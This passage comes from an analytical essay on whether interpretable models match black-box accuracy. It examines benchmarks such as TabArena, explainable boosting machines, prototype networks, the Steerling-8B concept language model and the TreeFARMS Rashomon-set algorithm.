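In the second well-known case, from the courts, Rudin states that the three-rule list CORELS found for Broward County predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. This shows that a tiny model can match the product courts use, but not that the list matches the best possible black box, because COMPAS may be far from the best. Her more relevant evidence comes from other studies, in which interpretable methods were about as accurate as standard machine learning methods for many definitions of re-offending and many types of crime.

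Tests on clean data also don't measure the effect of data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and Rudin writes that typing errors seem to be common. If each entry has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 73 percent of COMPAS forms would contain at least one error, compared with 3 percent for the rule list, which needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences. The rule list isn't automatically more accurate in practice, because a wrong age can reverse its prediction, while one error among 130 may barely change a COMPAS score. But a defendant can check the rule list's three entries in a few seconds.

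The idea that simple models do well on tabular data is old. Rudin and colleagues cite, among other evidence, a 1993 study by Robert Holte, who found that rules based on a single feature were nearly as accurate as the decision trees of the time on most of the datasets he tried. His result shows that many standard test problems were easy, or at least that one feature carried most of the signal, but it doesn't compare simple rules with modern black boxes.

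### A benchmark with stronger black boxes

A fair test of interpretable models needs strong black boxes for comparison. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected 51 datasets by hand and ran 16 kinds of model on them. For most models, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, then combined several of the resulting versions into an ensemble. They also ran AutoGluon, an automatic system that trains and combines many models, with a four-hour limit. According to *Position* (2026), 30 of the 51 tasks have yes-or-no outcomes, 8 have more than two classes, and 13 have numerical outcomes.

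The main interpretable model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a generalized additive model that can also include joint effects of two features. A user can plot every part of it. The benchmark also includes linear models, but no single decision trees.

Erickson and colleagues rank the models by Elo rating, in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. The tuned and combined EBM has a rating of 1,292, against 1,569 for the leader, a neural network called RealMLP, so RealMLP should beat the EBM on about five datasets out of six. The EBM ranks above tuned random forests (1,201) and two popular kinds of boosted trees at their default settings (1,229 and 1,206), but below a third kind, CatBoost, at its default settings (1,432). Linear models reach only 919.

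Results for single datasets are more informative than a ranking, which shows how often a model wins but not by how much. In this table, the first three columns of scores are AUCs for the linear model and the EBM, both tuned and combined, and for AutoGluon. The last column is the highest AUC that any method reached.

| Dataset | Linear | EBM | AutoGluon | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
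| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.788 |
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.794 | 0.796 |
| Polish bankruptcies | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| Customer churn | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.932 |
| Software defects | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.776 |
| Amazon employee access | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.882 | 0.883 |
| Coupons for drivers | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.847 | 0.852 |

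On the FICO data, an interpretable model still nearly matches the black boxes, even though this comparison includes much stronger ones. The random forest also does far better than in the 2024 comparison, with an AUC of 0.793 instead of 0.757, while the linear model falls behind. Erickson and colleagues warn that benchmarks often use different versions of the same dataset, so small differences between the two studies may not mean much. But the 2024 result probably understates how well random forests can do on credit data.

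The results are similar on the other lending datasets. On all four, the EBM's AUC is within 0.01 of the best method's. A linear model's is not, and on the credit card data it trails by more than 0.04. Much of the black boxes' advantage over a linear model on these data therefore comes from curved effects and simple interactions, which an additive model can also represent.

### How the count depends on the tolerance

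The EBM scored higher than AutoGluon on eight of the 30 binary classification datasets, and its median deficit across all 30 was about half a point. The best result from any method is a harsher benchmark, because more than 40 combinations of model and setting were tested on most datasets and the top score was probably partly due to chance.

The counts below, from the same published results, show how many of the 30 datasets would be near-ties with the best method at different tolerances.

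| Largest gap in AUC that counts as equal | EBM | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 30 | 24 |
| 2 points | 27 | 14 |
| 1 point | 19 | 6 |
| Half a point | 12 | 3 |

A claim that interpretable models are "as accurate" as black boxes means little without a stated tolerance. On the same data, an additive model matched the black boxes every time if the tolerance is five points, but usually failed to match them if it is half a point. The 38-dataset experiment also used a tolerance of five points, though in accuracy.

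The choice of measure matters as much. Erickson and colleagues also calculate the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given model's. For the EBM, the average is 14.4 percent, which sounds worse than a median gap of about one point. For yes-or-no outcomes, they define the error as one minus the AUC. On a dataset about airline customers, the EBM has an AUC of 0.986 and the best method 0.996. The difference is only one point, but the EBM ranks 14 of every 1,000 pairs of customers wrongly and the best method 4, so the best method's error is 71 percent lower. Whether that matters depends on the consequences of a wrong ranking.

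### Where the black boxes win

Three of the yes-or-no datasets have gaps of four points or more. The Amazon data, which concern whether employees should get access to a resource, consist mostly of codes for jobs, managers and departments. Rudin limits her claim to data with meaningful features, which arguably excludes bare code numbers. The coupon data do have meaningful features, such as the weather, the driver's destination and the type of coupon, yet the EBM trails by 4.5 points, and by four when compared with AutoGluon alone.

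The gaps for numerical outcomes are larger. Here the measure is the typical size of the prediction error, specifically the root mean squared error.

| Outcome | Lowest error of any method | EBM's error | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance expenses | 4,490 | 4,499 | 0.2% |
| Food delivery time | 7.36 | 7.41 | 0.7% |
| Strength of concrete | 4.12 | 4.37 | 6% |
| Price of diamonds | 510 | 612 | 20% |
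| Price of houses in Miami | 7,711 | 9,823 | 27% |
| Protein measurement | 2.91 | 4.23 | 45% |
| Noise from an aircraft wing | 1.07 | 1.94 | 80% |

On eight of the 13 datasets with numerical outcomes, the EBM's error is more than 10 percent above the lowest. Some tasks with more than two classes have similar gaps. On phishing website detection, the EBM's loss is about 60 percent higher than the best method's and no lower than a linear model's.

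This pattern partly fits the argument from noise. Physical laws largely determine how loud a wing is under given conditions, so there is a precise relationship to learn, and an additive model misses much of it. Medical bills and delivery times depend on events that nobody recorded, and there the additive model does about as well as anything else. But noise doesn't reliably predict whether an additive model will keep up. The software data are hard for every method, with a best AUC of 0.776, and the EBM still trails by four points. A lender that knows only that its outcomes are noisy can't tell whether its data resemble the FICO data or the software data.

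### Evidence on small trees

An EBM with dozens of curves is much more complex than the seven-leaf tree in the Rashomon set argument. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares interpretable methods, including small trees, on 216 datasets, 79 of which have yes-or-no outcomes. The researchers limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six because deeper trees would be hard to interpret. They also ran GOSDT, which searches for the best sparse tree.

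On datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the results of most methods overlapped heavily. EBMs had a slight advantage, and only naive Bayes, which treats features as independent, was clearly worse. The differences were much larger on datasets with numerical outcomes, where EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best and linear models did worst.

These results give some indirect support for the claim that small trees come close to black boxes. If small trees come close to EBMs on yes-or-no outcomes, and EBMs come close to black boxes, then small trees should also be fairly close to black boxes. But the two gaps add up, so a tree one point below an EBM that is one point below the best black box is two points below the black box. The two studies also used different datasets and measures, and results that overlap heavily across 79 datasets can still differ greatly on any one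 of them. A direct comparison of optimal small trees with tuned ensembles on the 30 TabArena tasks would be much better evidence.

In the 2026 keynote, Rudin argued that people believe in a trade-off because earlier researchers never optimized linear models and trees well enough, and so confused the limits of their algorithms with the limits of simple models. That is possible for a given dataset, and it was a fair objection to Breiman's use of CART. But if poor optimization were the main reason that small trees lose, GOSDT should stand out from ordinary decision trees, and in the comparison on 79 datasets it did not. The researchers describe its advantage as competitive accuracy with smaller trees, which are still useful because they are easier to read.

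The researchers also cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, but note that it concentrates on generalized additive models and leaves out other interpretable methods. The comparison therefore supports roughly the same conclusion as the EBM results, but not a broader one about scorecards or small trees.

### Sample size and pretrained models

Tabular foundation models weaken the advantage that simple models have when records are scarce. Developers pretrain such a model on a huge number of other tables, often artificial ones. The model can then make predictions for a new table without the usual fitting, so it doesn't have to learn everything from, for example, a lender's 1,000 records.

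In the benchmark, one of these models, TabPFNv2, ranked far above the other methods on datasets with up to 10,000 training records, though again the scores themselves could be close. On the German credit data (1,000 applicants), TabPFNv2 scored 0.792 and the EBM 0.787. On a diabetes dataset of similar size, TabPFNv2's best score was 0.844 and the EBM's was 0.840. Scores varied by about 0.02 between test folds, so a lender with one such dataset could hardly tell the two models apart.

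More data make a difference easier to detect but don't necessarily make it larger. The EBM's deficit is 0.4 points on the credit card data, which has 30,000 records, and 0.2 points on Give Me Some Credit, which has 150,000. The 0.2-point deficit is about as large as the variation between folds. A lender that collects more records may therefore detect a real advantage for the black box that is too small to matter.

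Black boxes are also improving faster than additive models. Kalelioğlu's 2026 *Tabular Models Benchmark* compared 13 models on 19 datasets. The newest foundation models had Elo ratings between about 1,300 and 1,500, while logistic regression had 554. These results need some caution because the
benchmark comes from a consultancy, doesn't appear to include an EBM, and puts logistic regression slightly above XGBoost, a kind of boosted trees that ranked far above linear models in TabArena. But any claim that an interpretable model equals "the best black box" depends on which black boxes existed at the time. A tie with the boosted trees of 2024 isn't evidence of a tie with the foundation models of late 2026, except where noise leaves no room for improvement.

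### Which datasets, and which features

No collection of datasets is a random sample of the problems that lenders and hospitals face. Erickson and colleagues started with 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier collections and kept only 51. The ones they rejected included duplicates, tiny datasets, images converted into tables, and data generated from formulas. Rudin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McElfresh and colleagues as evidence against a trade-off, but only 13 of its 196 datasets would meet these criteria. That study is also mainly about when neural networks beat boosted trees, so much of it compares one black box with another.

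The choice of datasets could favour either side. Erickson and colleagues had a rule against trivial datasets, including those on which several models tie exactly for first place. Such a rule could remove cases in which simple models do as well as possible, but they found no trivial datasets among those that met their other criteria. They also excluded datasets with fewer than 500 training records, where simple models might have done better.

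Benchmarks of this kind also keep the data fixed, whereas Rudin wants analysts to improve the features after studying a model. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they added no features of their own and that doing so could change the ranking. Rudin said in her keynote that when she worked on New York's electrical grid, the engineers could not make sense of a black box's recommendations about which manholes to repair, but they could point out mistakes in the interpretable models that replaced it.

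This is a good reason to build an interpretable model first, but it doesn't show that the final model must be interpretable. The fair comparison is between that model and a new black box trained on the engineers' corrected features. For the electrical grid, the two would probably have performed similarly, since the choice of algorithm made little difference there. For the coupon data, nobody knows whether a person could invent features that close the four-point gap.

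### Whether the additive models are readable

All of these results depend on counting the EBM as interpretable, which is debatable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise effects in such models are often so irregular that nobody can interpret them or compare them with what experts know. A loan officer can plot the joint effect of income and debt as a contour map, but if the map is full of small peaks and dips, the officer can't tell whether a particular dip is a real effect or an accident of the sample.

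Koike's alternative restricts each pairwise effect to a single smooth hill, whose sides may fall at different rates. On six datasets, this simpler model was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairwise effects, and it approached the accuracy of those with them. This suggests that making the model more readable still reduced accuracy, though apparently only a little. Koike also found a trade-off between accuracy and the number of components a person has to inspect. Rudin accepts this familiar trade-off between accuracy and size, which here occurs within a class of models that people already call interpretable.

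The version of the EBM in the benchmark is even harder to read. Erickson and colleagues trained eight copies on different parts of the data and averaged their predictions, then combined models with different settings. Averaging the scores before converting them to probabilities still gives a single additive model with averaged curves, but averaging the probabilities generally doesn't. A simpler version seems to do almost as well, since the EBM scored 0.799 on the FICO data both with default settings and after tuning and combining. But even the default version was an average of eight models, so the benchmark doesn't show exactly how accurate a single EBM would be.

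The evidence that interpretable models match black boxes is strongest for the least readable of them. For models that fit on an index card, the evidence comes mainly from particular cases, such as the FICO data and predicting re-arrest, where researchers have built and tested one.

### One point in 10,000 decisions

A gap of one percentage point in accuracy adds up over many decisions. Suppose a lender decides on 10,000 applications. Its boosted trees would get 20.4 percent wrong, or 2,040, and its small tree would get 21.4 percent wrong, or 2,140. Choosing the small tree would mean 100 more mistakes.

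The choice of model affects many more than 100 applicants. If the two models disagree about 700 applicants, the boosted trees are correct on 400 and the single tree on 300. Switching to the single tree would then correct 300 decisions and introduce 400 new errors. An error can be a loan to someone who defaults or a refusal to someone who would have repaid. If a bad loan costs the lender $5,000 and a wrongful refusal costs $500, the 100 additional errors would cost $500,000 if they were all bad loans and $50,000 if they were all wrongful refusals. The accuracy gap is the same in both cases, so a lender should compare costs as well as error rates.

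The lender also needs enough test cases to detect the gap. If the two models disagree on 7% of cases, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.26 points on 10,000 cases, so a one-point gap would be clear. On 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.84 points, and the tree could come out ahead by luck. Many published ties between readable models and black boxes come from test sets of about that size, which are too small to rule out a one-point loss.

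## Evidence from images and language models

The comparisons so far all use tables, whose columns mean something to a person before anyone fits a model. Photographs and text have no such columns. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high is a list of 150,528 numbers, and moving a bird slightly to the left changes most of them without changing the bird. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token such as "bank" means little without the tokens around it. So a simple model can't be defined as one that uses few features, and a proof would need a different class of simple models.

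The argument from noise is also weaker for photographs. A loan default depends on future events, but a photographed bird already belongs to a species, and experts would usually agree on which one. With so little label noise, fewer models come within a fixed tolerance of the best model's accuracy.

Text is noisier, because a sentence can reasonably continue in many ways. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extrapolated the loss of ordinary language models to unlimited size and data. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the actual next token. They estimated that a loss of 1.857 would remain, which corresponds to a probability of about 16 percent, and 1.193, or about 30 percent, for the same kind of model with an added module. Neither figure is a reliable measure of noise, because the two differ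 and the unpredictability of text can't depend on the model, but both are far from zero. Many language models may therefore predict text about equally well. Noise gives less reason to expect ties on the tests that people use to compare these models, though, because a sum or an exam question usually has one right answer.

### Many good networks, perhaps none of them readable

Noise is one reason why many networks can do equally well, but there are others. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats the existence of many equally good networks as a problem. Madsen and colleagues cite it for the finding that networks with the same performance can differ in their internal mechanisms.

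This evidence supports the first two steps of the Rashomon set argument, that good models are numerous and diverse, but does not support the next step, that one of them is interpretable. The differences between models can even make it harder to explain a black box afterward, since an explanation of one network may be false of another.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, gives an example with invented credit scores. A formula generates 10,000 scores from four features:

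$$850 + 2.5\,\text{history} - 15\,\text{inquiries} - 4\,\text{delinquencies} - 100\,\text{utilization}.$$

Li trained five kinds of black box on these data, all with low error, and used SHAP, a standard method, to divide each prediction among the features. By the true formula, utilization matters slightly more than delinquencies (25 against 24). For one of the networks, SHAP gave the reverse order (22.6 against 25.4). Li concludes that finite data alone can't determine which account is true.

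That conclusion is too strong for this example. The formula has no noise term, so fitting a weighted sum to five suitable records recovers it exactly. An interpretable model exists and resolves the disagreement only because Li generated the data from one, not because of how many black boxes fit the data.

### How prototype networks and concept bottlenecks work

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* that deep networks are far more accurate on images than traditional interpretable models. This concession is notable because Rudin is a co-author. Instead of using a traditional model, they make part of a deep network readable. A prototype network, or ProtoPNet, classifies a photograph in three steps.

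1. An ordinary image network, called the backbone, turns the photograph into a coarse grid, with a list of numbers for each cell.
2. The network compares each cell with a collection of prototypes, which represent parts of training photographs, such as a particular bird's head. For each prototype it keeps the highest similarity it finds anywhere in the grid.
3. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities, and the network converts the scores into probabilities.

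Suppose two species each have a head prototype with weight 3 and a wing prototype with weight 2. A photograph has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the first species' prototypes and 0.5 and 0.4 to the second's. The weighted sums are 3.6 and 2.3, which give the first species a probability of 79 percent. A birdwatcher can look at the four prototypes, check the sums, and object if one prototype shows a branch instead of a wing.

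The last step is as readable as a scorecard, but its inputs come from a black box, so the birdwatcher can't check why the backbone gave the two heads a similarity of 0.8. Donnelly and colleagues themselves mention "standing concerns" about how interpretable these networks are.

Concept bottleneck models base their predictions on named concepts instead of image patches. In the design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network first predicts concepts chosen by people, such as "hooked bill" or "white throat", and then predicts the species from a weighted sum of those concepts alone. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the species, and it penalizes errors in both.

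The concept names can mislead. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a number labelled "sports" may also carry information about gender because that helps the final prediction. Researchers call this concept leakage. The arithmetic is still correct, but the label describes only part of what the number encodes. A fixed list of concepts may also omit something useful. Later designs add unnamed concepts or relax the bottleneck to recover accuracy, which suggests that the strict version had lost some.

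It is hard to say how much accuracy these designs give up. Rudin has claimed that prototype networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they derive from. The 2025 experiments compare ways of editing a prototype network, so they don't test whether prototype networks are as accurate as unrestricted ones. Donnelly and colleagues spent 72 hours of processor time tuning the prototype network for each combination of dataset and backbone. A fair test would require tuning the same backbone without prototypes for just as long.

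### A Rashomon set of prototype networks

Donnelly and colleagues computed a Rashomon set, which they say is the first for an image task. The set of all good prototype networks is far too complicated to compute, so they trained one network, froze its backbone and prototypes, and varied only the weights in the final sum. The problem then becomes a form of logistic regression, which has a single lowest loss.

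Let $w^*$ be the weights with the lowest loss and $H$ a matrix that describes how sharply the loss rises in each direction from there. Near $w^*$ the loss is approximately quadratic, so the weights within a tolerance $\theta$ are roughly those that satisfy

$$(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*) \le 2\theta.$$

This region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species there are 400,000 weights, and $H$ has 160 billion entries. The researchers let each prototype count only toward its own species, which reduces $H$ to four million entries. (They give the storage as 5.12 terabytes before and 128 megabytes after, but these appear to be numbers of bits, so the true sizes are an eighth of that.)

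To remove a prototype, the algorithm looks for points in the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. These points form a smaller ellipsoid, so a user can then remove another prototype. If no such points exist, the prototype is essential at that tolerance. A user can also require a minimum weight for a prototype, but the remaining region is then no longer an ellipsoid and is harder to search. If no model meets the user's requirements, the algorithm adds new prototypes from randomly chosen patches of the training images.

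The other weights must usually change too. Suppose two prototypes respond to nearly the same photographs and each has a weight of 0.3, with

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}4 & 3.9\\ 3.9 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Setting the first weight to zero raises the loss by 0.18, but by only 0.009 if the second weight also rises to 0.59. At a tolerance of 0.02, the first prototype can therefore be removed only if the second replaces it. In a real network trained on bird images, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

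Donnelly and colleagues tested the method with six backbones on photographs of birds, cars and dogs. Computing the set took less than 20 minutes for all 18 combinations, and test accuracy fell little, if at all, as they removed up to 100 random prototypes. In another test, they added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, so that the network learned to recognize squares. Thirty-one people recruited online then used the method to remove the prototypes that responded to squares, an average of about 81 each. Validation accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 when the researchers simply deleted the same prototypes.

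One network sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories using 21 prototypes. Ten of them either duplicated another prototype or did not focus on the lesion. When the researchers removed nine of the ten, test accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 percent. The algorithm classified the tenth as essential, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 percent. So every accurate model in this set relied on a prototype that seemed medically irrelevant. The set includes only models with the same backbone, and a different backbone might not need that prototype.

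These experiments are evidence that a Rashomon set can offer a choice among interpretable models, which was also the benefit of a large set in Theorem 7. They aren't evidence that a readable model will perform well whenever many black boxes do, because the researchers started with a prototype network and every member of the set is a variant of it. The size of the set isn't evidence for this either, because any positive tolerance gives an ellipsoid with infinitely many points.

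### A language model with named concepts

A researcher quoted earlier said that nobody knew what interpretability would mean for language models. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, propose an answer and build a model to fit it. They want people to be able to trace an output to words in the prompt, to named concepts and to similar training texts. They do not claim that a person can understand the whole network.

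Their model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters. Like other language models, it uses a transformer to turn the text into a list of numbers $h$ at each position, and a final layer turns $h$ into a score for every possible token. Between the two they insert a concept module, which splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of named concepts, $\hat u$ is a weighted sum of unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the final layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

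The names come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts, which the team built by having other language models label short passages of text. During training, one penalty pushes the named concepts to match these labels. Other penalties push the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, without duplicating them. Training also randomly drops some of the remainder so that the model learns not to depend on it. Later in training, the team limits each position to its 32 strongest named and 128 strongest unnamed concepts.

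Steerling is also trained to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting only the next one. A user can therefore hide a word in the prompt and see how the output changes, without giving the model a kind of input that was absent from its training.

Any transformer fits the equation for $h$, even with both concept parts set to zero, because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder. If every such model counted as interpretable, the simple class would be the same as the complex class, and an accurate interpretable model would trivially exist. To be nontrivial, the claim must limit the remainder, and preferably the unnamed part too.

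By the team's measure, concepts account for 87.6 percent of the scores in the base model and 89.3 percent after training to follow instructions. The measure counts both named and unnamed concepts, so it does not show how much of the scores a person could understand. It also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If named concepts contribute +10 to a token's score, unnamed ones −9 and the remainder +1, the measure is 95 percent, even though the remainder makes up half of the total score of 2.

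Removing the remainder would raise the measure to 100 percent. Madsen and colleagues, who argue against a trade-off, tried this but kept the remainder because removing it lost too much capability. Their result is evidence of a trade-off.

There is better evidence that the concepts affect what the model writes. When the researchers strengthened randomly chosen concepts in an early version, an automatic judge rated the concept's presence at 1.07 out of 2, compared with 0.91 when they asked for the concept in the prompt. Strengthening gave lower text quality than prompting, 0.97 compared with 1.59. Further training raised the ratings for strengthened concepts to 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality.

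### What the concept module costs

The cleanest test of how much the module hurts performance compares models that differ only in the module. Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without it, on the same data, over a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. Their fitted curves show that a thousandfold increase in computing power reduces a standard model's loss by 34 percent without the module and 38 percent with it. For models that fill in hidden tokens, the reductions are 31 percent without it and 39 percent with it.

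The models with concepts thus improve faster with scale, but probably because the small ones start with a handicap. The library has a fixed size, so the module makes up about 89 percent of a model with ten million parameters but only 4 percent of Steerling. The researchers therefore suspect that their curves are too steep. Their results are reasonable evidence that the penalty doesn't grow with scale, but weaker evidence that it is small, because the rate of improvement doesn't measure the gap at a given size.

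The table compares the full-sized model with other developers' models. It gives average scores in percent, over seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions that follow instructions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
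| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling as within about 10 percent of its peers. That is roughly right for the base models, which average 57.8, but Steerling is 26 percent below the instruction-following peers' average of 45.4. LLaDA, the most similar in design because it also fills in hidden tokens, leads Steerling by 10 points in the first column and 21 in the second.

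The module may not be responsible for these gaps. The peers all used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The team also reports mistakes unrelated to concepts, including too little mathematics and code in the training data and a schedule that hid too many tokens late in training. Training a second eight-billion-parameter model in the same way but without the module would separate the module's effect from these other causes. The peers are also small models released between 2023 and early 2025, so even matching all of them would not show that an interpretable model can perform as well as the strongest language models.

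Madsen and colleagues say that their method constrains the Rashomon set, because every training run uses the same concepts even if its parameters differ, but they don't measure the set. They cite the 2022 paper by Semenova and her co-authors as showing that these sets are large in practice, but that paper measured them for decision trees on tabular data. Steerling is evidence of what one team could build, and the team didn't use the argument from large sets to build it.

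### Proving that useful explanations exist

Li does rely on that argument, but applies it to explanations instead of models. An explanation $E$ is a text about how the features relate to the outcome, and $f_E$ is the model that results when a language model reads $E$ and then makes predictions. The "Rashomon explanation" is the set

$$\{E : d(E,E_S)\le\theta \ \text{ and } \ f_E\in R_{\text{set}}(F,\theta)\},$$

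where $E_S$ is the true explanation and $d$ measures the distance from it. A member must therefore be close to the truth and also lead to near-best predictions.

Li's theorem that this set is not empty has two main assumptions. First, all the candidate models come from explanations, and the method draws a finite number of explanations at random. Second, an explanation far from the truth always leads to worse predictions, by at least an amount that grows with the distance. The proof applies Theorem 6, the random-draw theorem from the 2022 paper. For 98 percent confidence with 50 explanations, about 8.8 percent of the explanations the method might draw would have to be good.

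Random draws are more natural here than for decision trees, because language models do produce varied texts at random. But the ratio isn't needed to show that the set has a member. The first assumption implies that the best model in the class comes from some explanation. The second implies that this explanation is at distance zero from the truth, since otherwise its predictions would be worse than the best model's. The explanation therefore belongs to the set at any tolerance. The ratio affects only whether a limited number of draws will find a member.

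The second assumption is also hard to reconcile with the Rashomon effect. It implies that all near-best models have explanations close to the truth, and so close to one another. Neither Breiman's regressions nor Li's own five black boxes fit that pattern.

Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't establish that an interpretable model exists. A large language model makes the predictions, and a person who reads the explanation still can't follow how the model uses it. The definition also doesn't limit the length of an explanation. One of Li's examples is "high balance raises churn risk when tenure is low", where churn means that a customer leaves the bank. A bank clerk applying this would have to guess what counts as a high balance or low tenure, and how much the risk rises. If a person could get the same predictions from the explanation alone, the explanation itself would be an interpretable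 model, but the theorem doesn't require this.

In the experiments, one language model writes an explanation, another predicts from it, and a third uses the errors to revise the instructions for writing explanations. The data are tables, and Li leaves images and text to future work. On data from 165,034 bank customers, the system predicted with 92.1 percent accuracy who would leave, against 90.2 percent for the winner of a public contest on the same data. Explanations didn't automatically improve accuracy. The language model reached 90.3 percent without one, but only 73.6 percent with one that it wrote once and never revised.

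The explanations raised accuracy more on records of which live streams people clicked, from 65.0 to 77.1 percent. The best specialized network reached 76.1 percent and logistic regression 74.8 percent.

The bank comparison also included a sparse decision tree, which a clerk could apply without a language model. The tree's accuracy was 85.2 percent. Its AUC was 0.892, compared with 0.906 for the contest winner and 0.912 for Li's system. Whether an accurate interpretable model exists for these customers depends on whether the bank can accept that tree or find a better one.

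## Algorithms that find interpretable models in the Rashomon set

Standard decision tree methods return a single tree, but since 2022 researchers have published algorithms that list all or almost all of the near-best trees for a dataset. Finding even one optimal tree is computationally hard in the worst case, so these algorithms work only if they can rule out most trees without building them.

### How TreeFARMS scores a tree

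Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, presented TreeFARMS, the first algorithm that lists a complete Rashomon set of sparse decision trees. It gives a tree $t$ with $H_t$ leaves the score

$$\text{Obj}(t) = \hat L(t) + \lambda H_t,$$

which is the training error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ per leaf. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the best score. The tolerance is therefore a proportion of the best score, and it covers size as well as error.

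Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the lender's best-scoring tree has four leaves and misclassifies 223 of the 1,000 borrowers. Its score is 0.223 + 0.04 = 0.263. With $\epsilon$ at 5 percent, the threshold is 0.276. A five-leaf tree with 220 mistakes scores 0.270, so it is in the set. An eight-leaf tree with 205 mistakes is more accurate than the best-scoring tree, but its score of 0.285 is too high for the set.

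### Discarding trees before building them

TreeFARMS grows trees one question at a time. In a partial tree, some leaves are final and others can still be split by further questions. For each partial tree, TreeFARMS computes a lower bound on the score of any finished version. If that bound is above the threshold, it discards the partial tree and everything that could grow from it.

Suppose a partial tree first splits borrowers by whether their income is below $50,000. It predicts that those below will repay, which is wrong for 240 of them. The other branch is still open. If it ended up with no errors, the score would be 0.240 plus 0.02 for two leaves, or 0.260. This is below 0.276, so the simplest test does not rule out the partial tree.

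But some mistakes on the open branch are unavoidable. If three of five borrowers with identical records repaid and two defaulted, every model gets at least two of them wrong. Suppose such mistakes add up to 30 on the open branch. The lower bound then rises to 0.290, and the algorithm discards the partial tree. With ten yes-or-no features and a depth limit of three, this one comparison eliminates 9,216 trees with three more questions on the open branch, and all the smaller ones.

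The algorithm also looks one split ahead. If a partial tree's lower bound plus the penalty for another leaf exceeds the threshold, the algorithm adds no more splits to that tree.

Xin and colleagues built TreeFARMS by modifying GOSDT, the algorithm that finds a single best sparse tree. They run GOSDT once to get the best score, then run it again with the Rashomon threshold as the cut-off. They also switch off two shortcuts that are safe when finding one best tree but could delete near-best ones. Every remaining bound describes the best case, so the search never discards a member of the set.

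### Storing millions of trees

There can be too many surviving trees to list individually, so TreeFARMS saves space by grouping them. Different series of questions may lead to the same group of borrowers, and the algorithm solves the problem for that group only once. For each group of borrowers, it also stores subtrees with the same score together.

An appendix to *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* illustrates this with ten records and a threshold of 0.40. The first question sends five records to each side. The left side has five possible subtrees and the right side has three, which makes 15 combinations. But the left subtrees have only three different scores and the right subtrees have two, so the algorithm checks six sums.

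| | Right side scores 0.20 (1 subtree) | Right side scores 0.10 (2 subtrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Left side scores 0.30 (1 subtree) | 0.50: discard | 0.40: keep 2 trees |
| Left side scores 0.20 (2 subtrees) | 0.40: keep 2 trees | 0.30: keep 4 trees |
| Left side scores 0.10 (2 subtrees) | 0.30: keep 2 trees | 0.20: keep 4 trees |

The algorithm keeps 14 trees in three groups, with scores of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Grouping saves much more on real data, because only about 1,000 error rates are possible on a dataset of 1,000 records, however many trees there are. The algorithm also stores the number of trees in each group, so it can draw a tree at random without listing the rest.

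### How many trees it found

The table shows some of the results for $\lambda=0.01$ and a tolerance of 10 percent (15 percent for the votes). Each count is the published running time multiplied by the published number of trees found per second.

| Dataset | Records | Yes-or-no features | Time | Trees in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 6,907 | 12 | 3 seconds | 265,000 |
| Monk2 (an artificial puzzle) | 169 | 11 | 46 seconds | 106 million |
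| Coupons for expensive restaurants | 1,417 | 15 | 5 minutes | 440 million |
| FICO credit data | 10,459 | 17 | 64 minutes | 81,000 |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 32 | 17 seconds | 1 |

These counts depend heavily on the settings. For COMPAS, a penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15 percent give about $10^{12}$ trees, too many to store, while Rudin and colleagues display a set of 1,365 trees for the same data.

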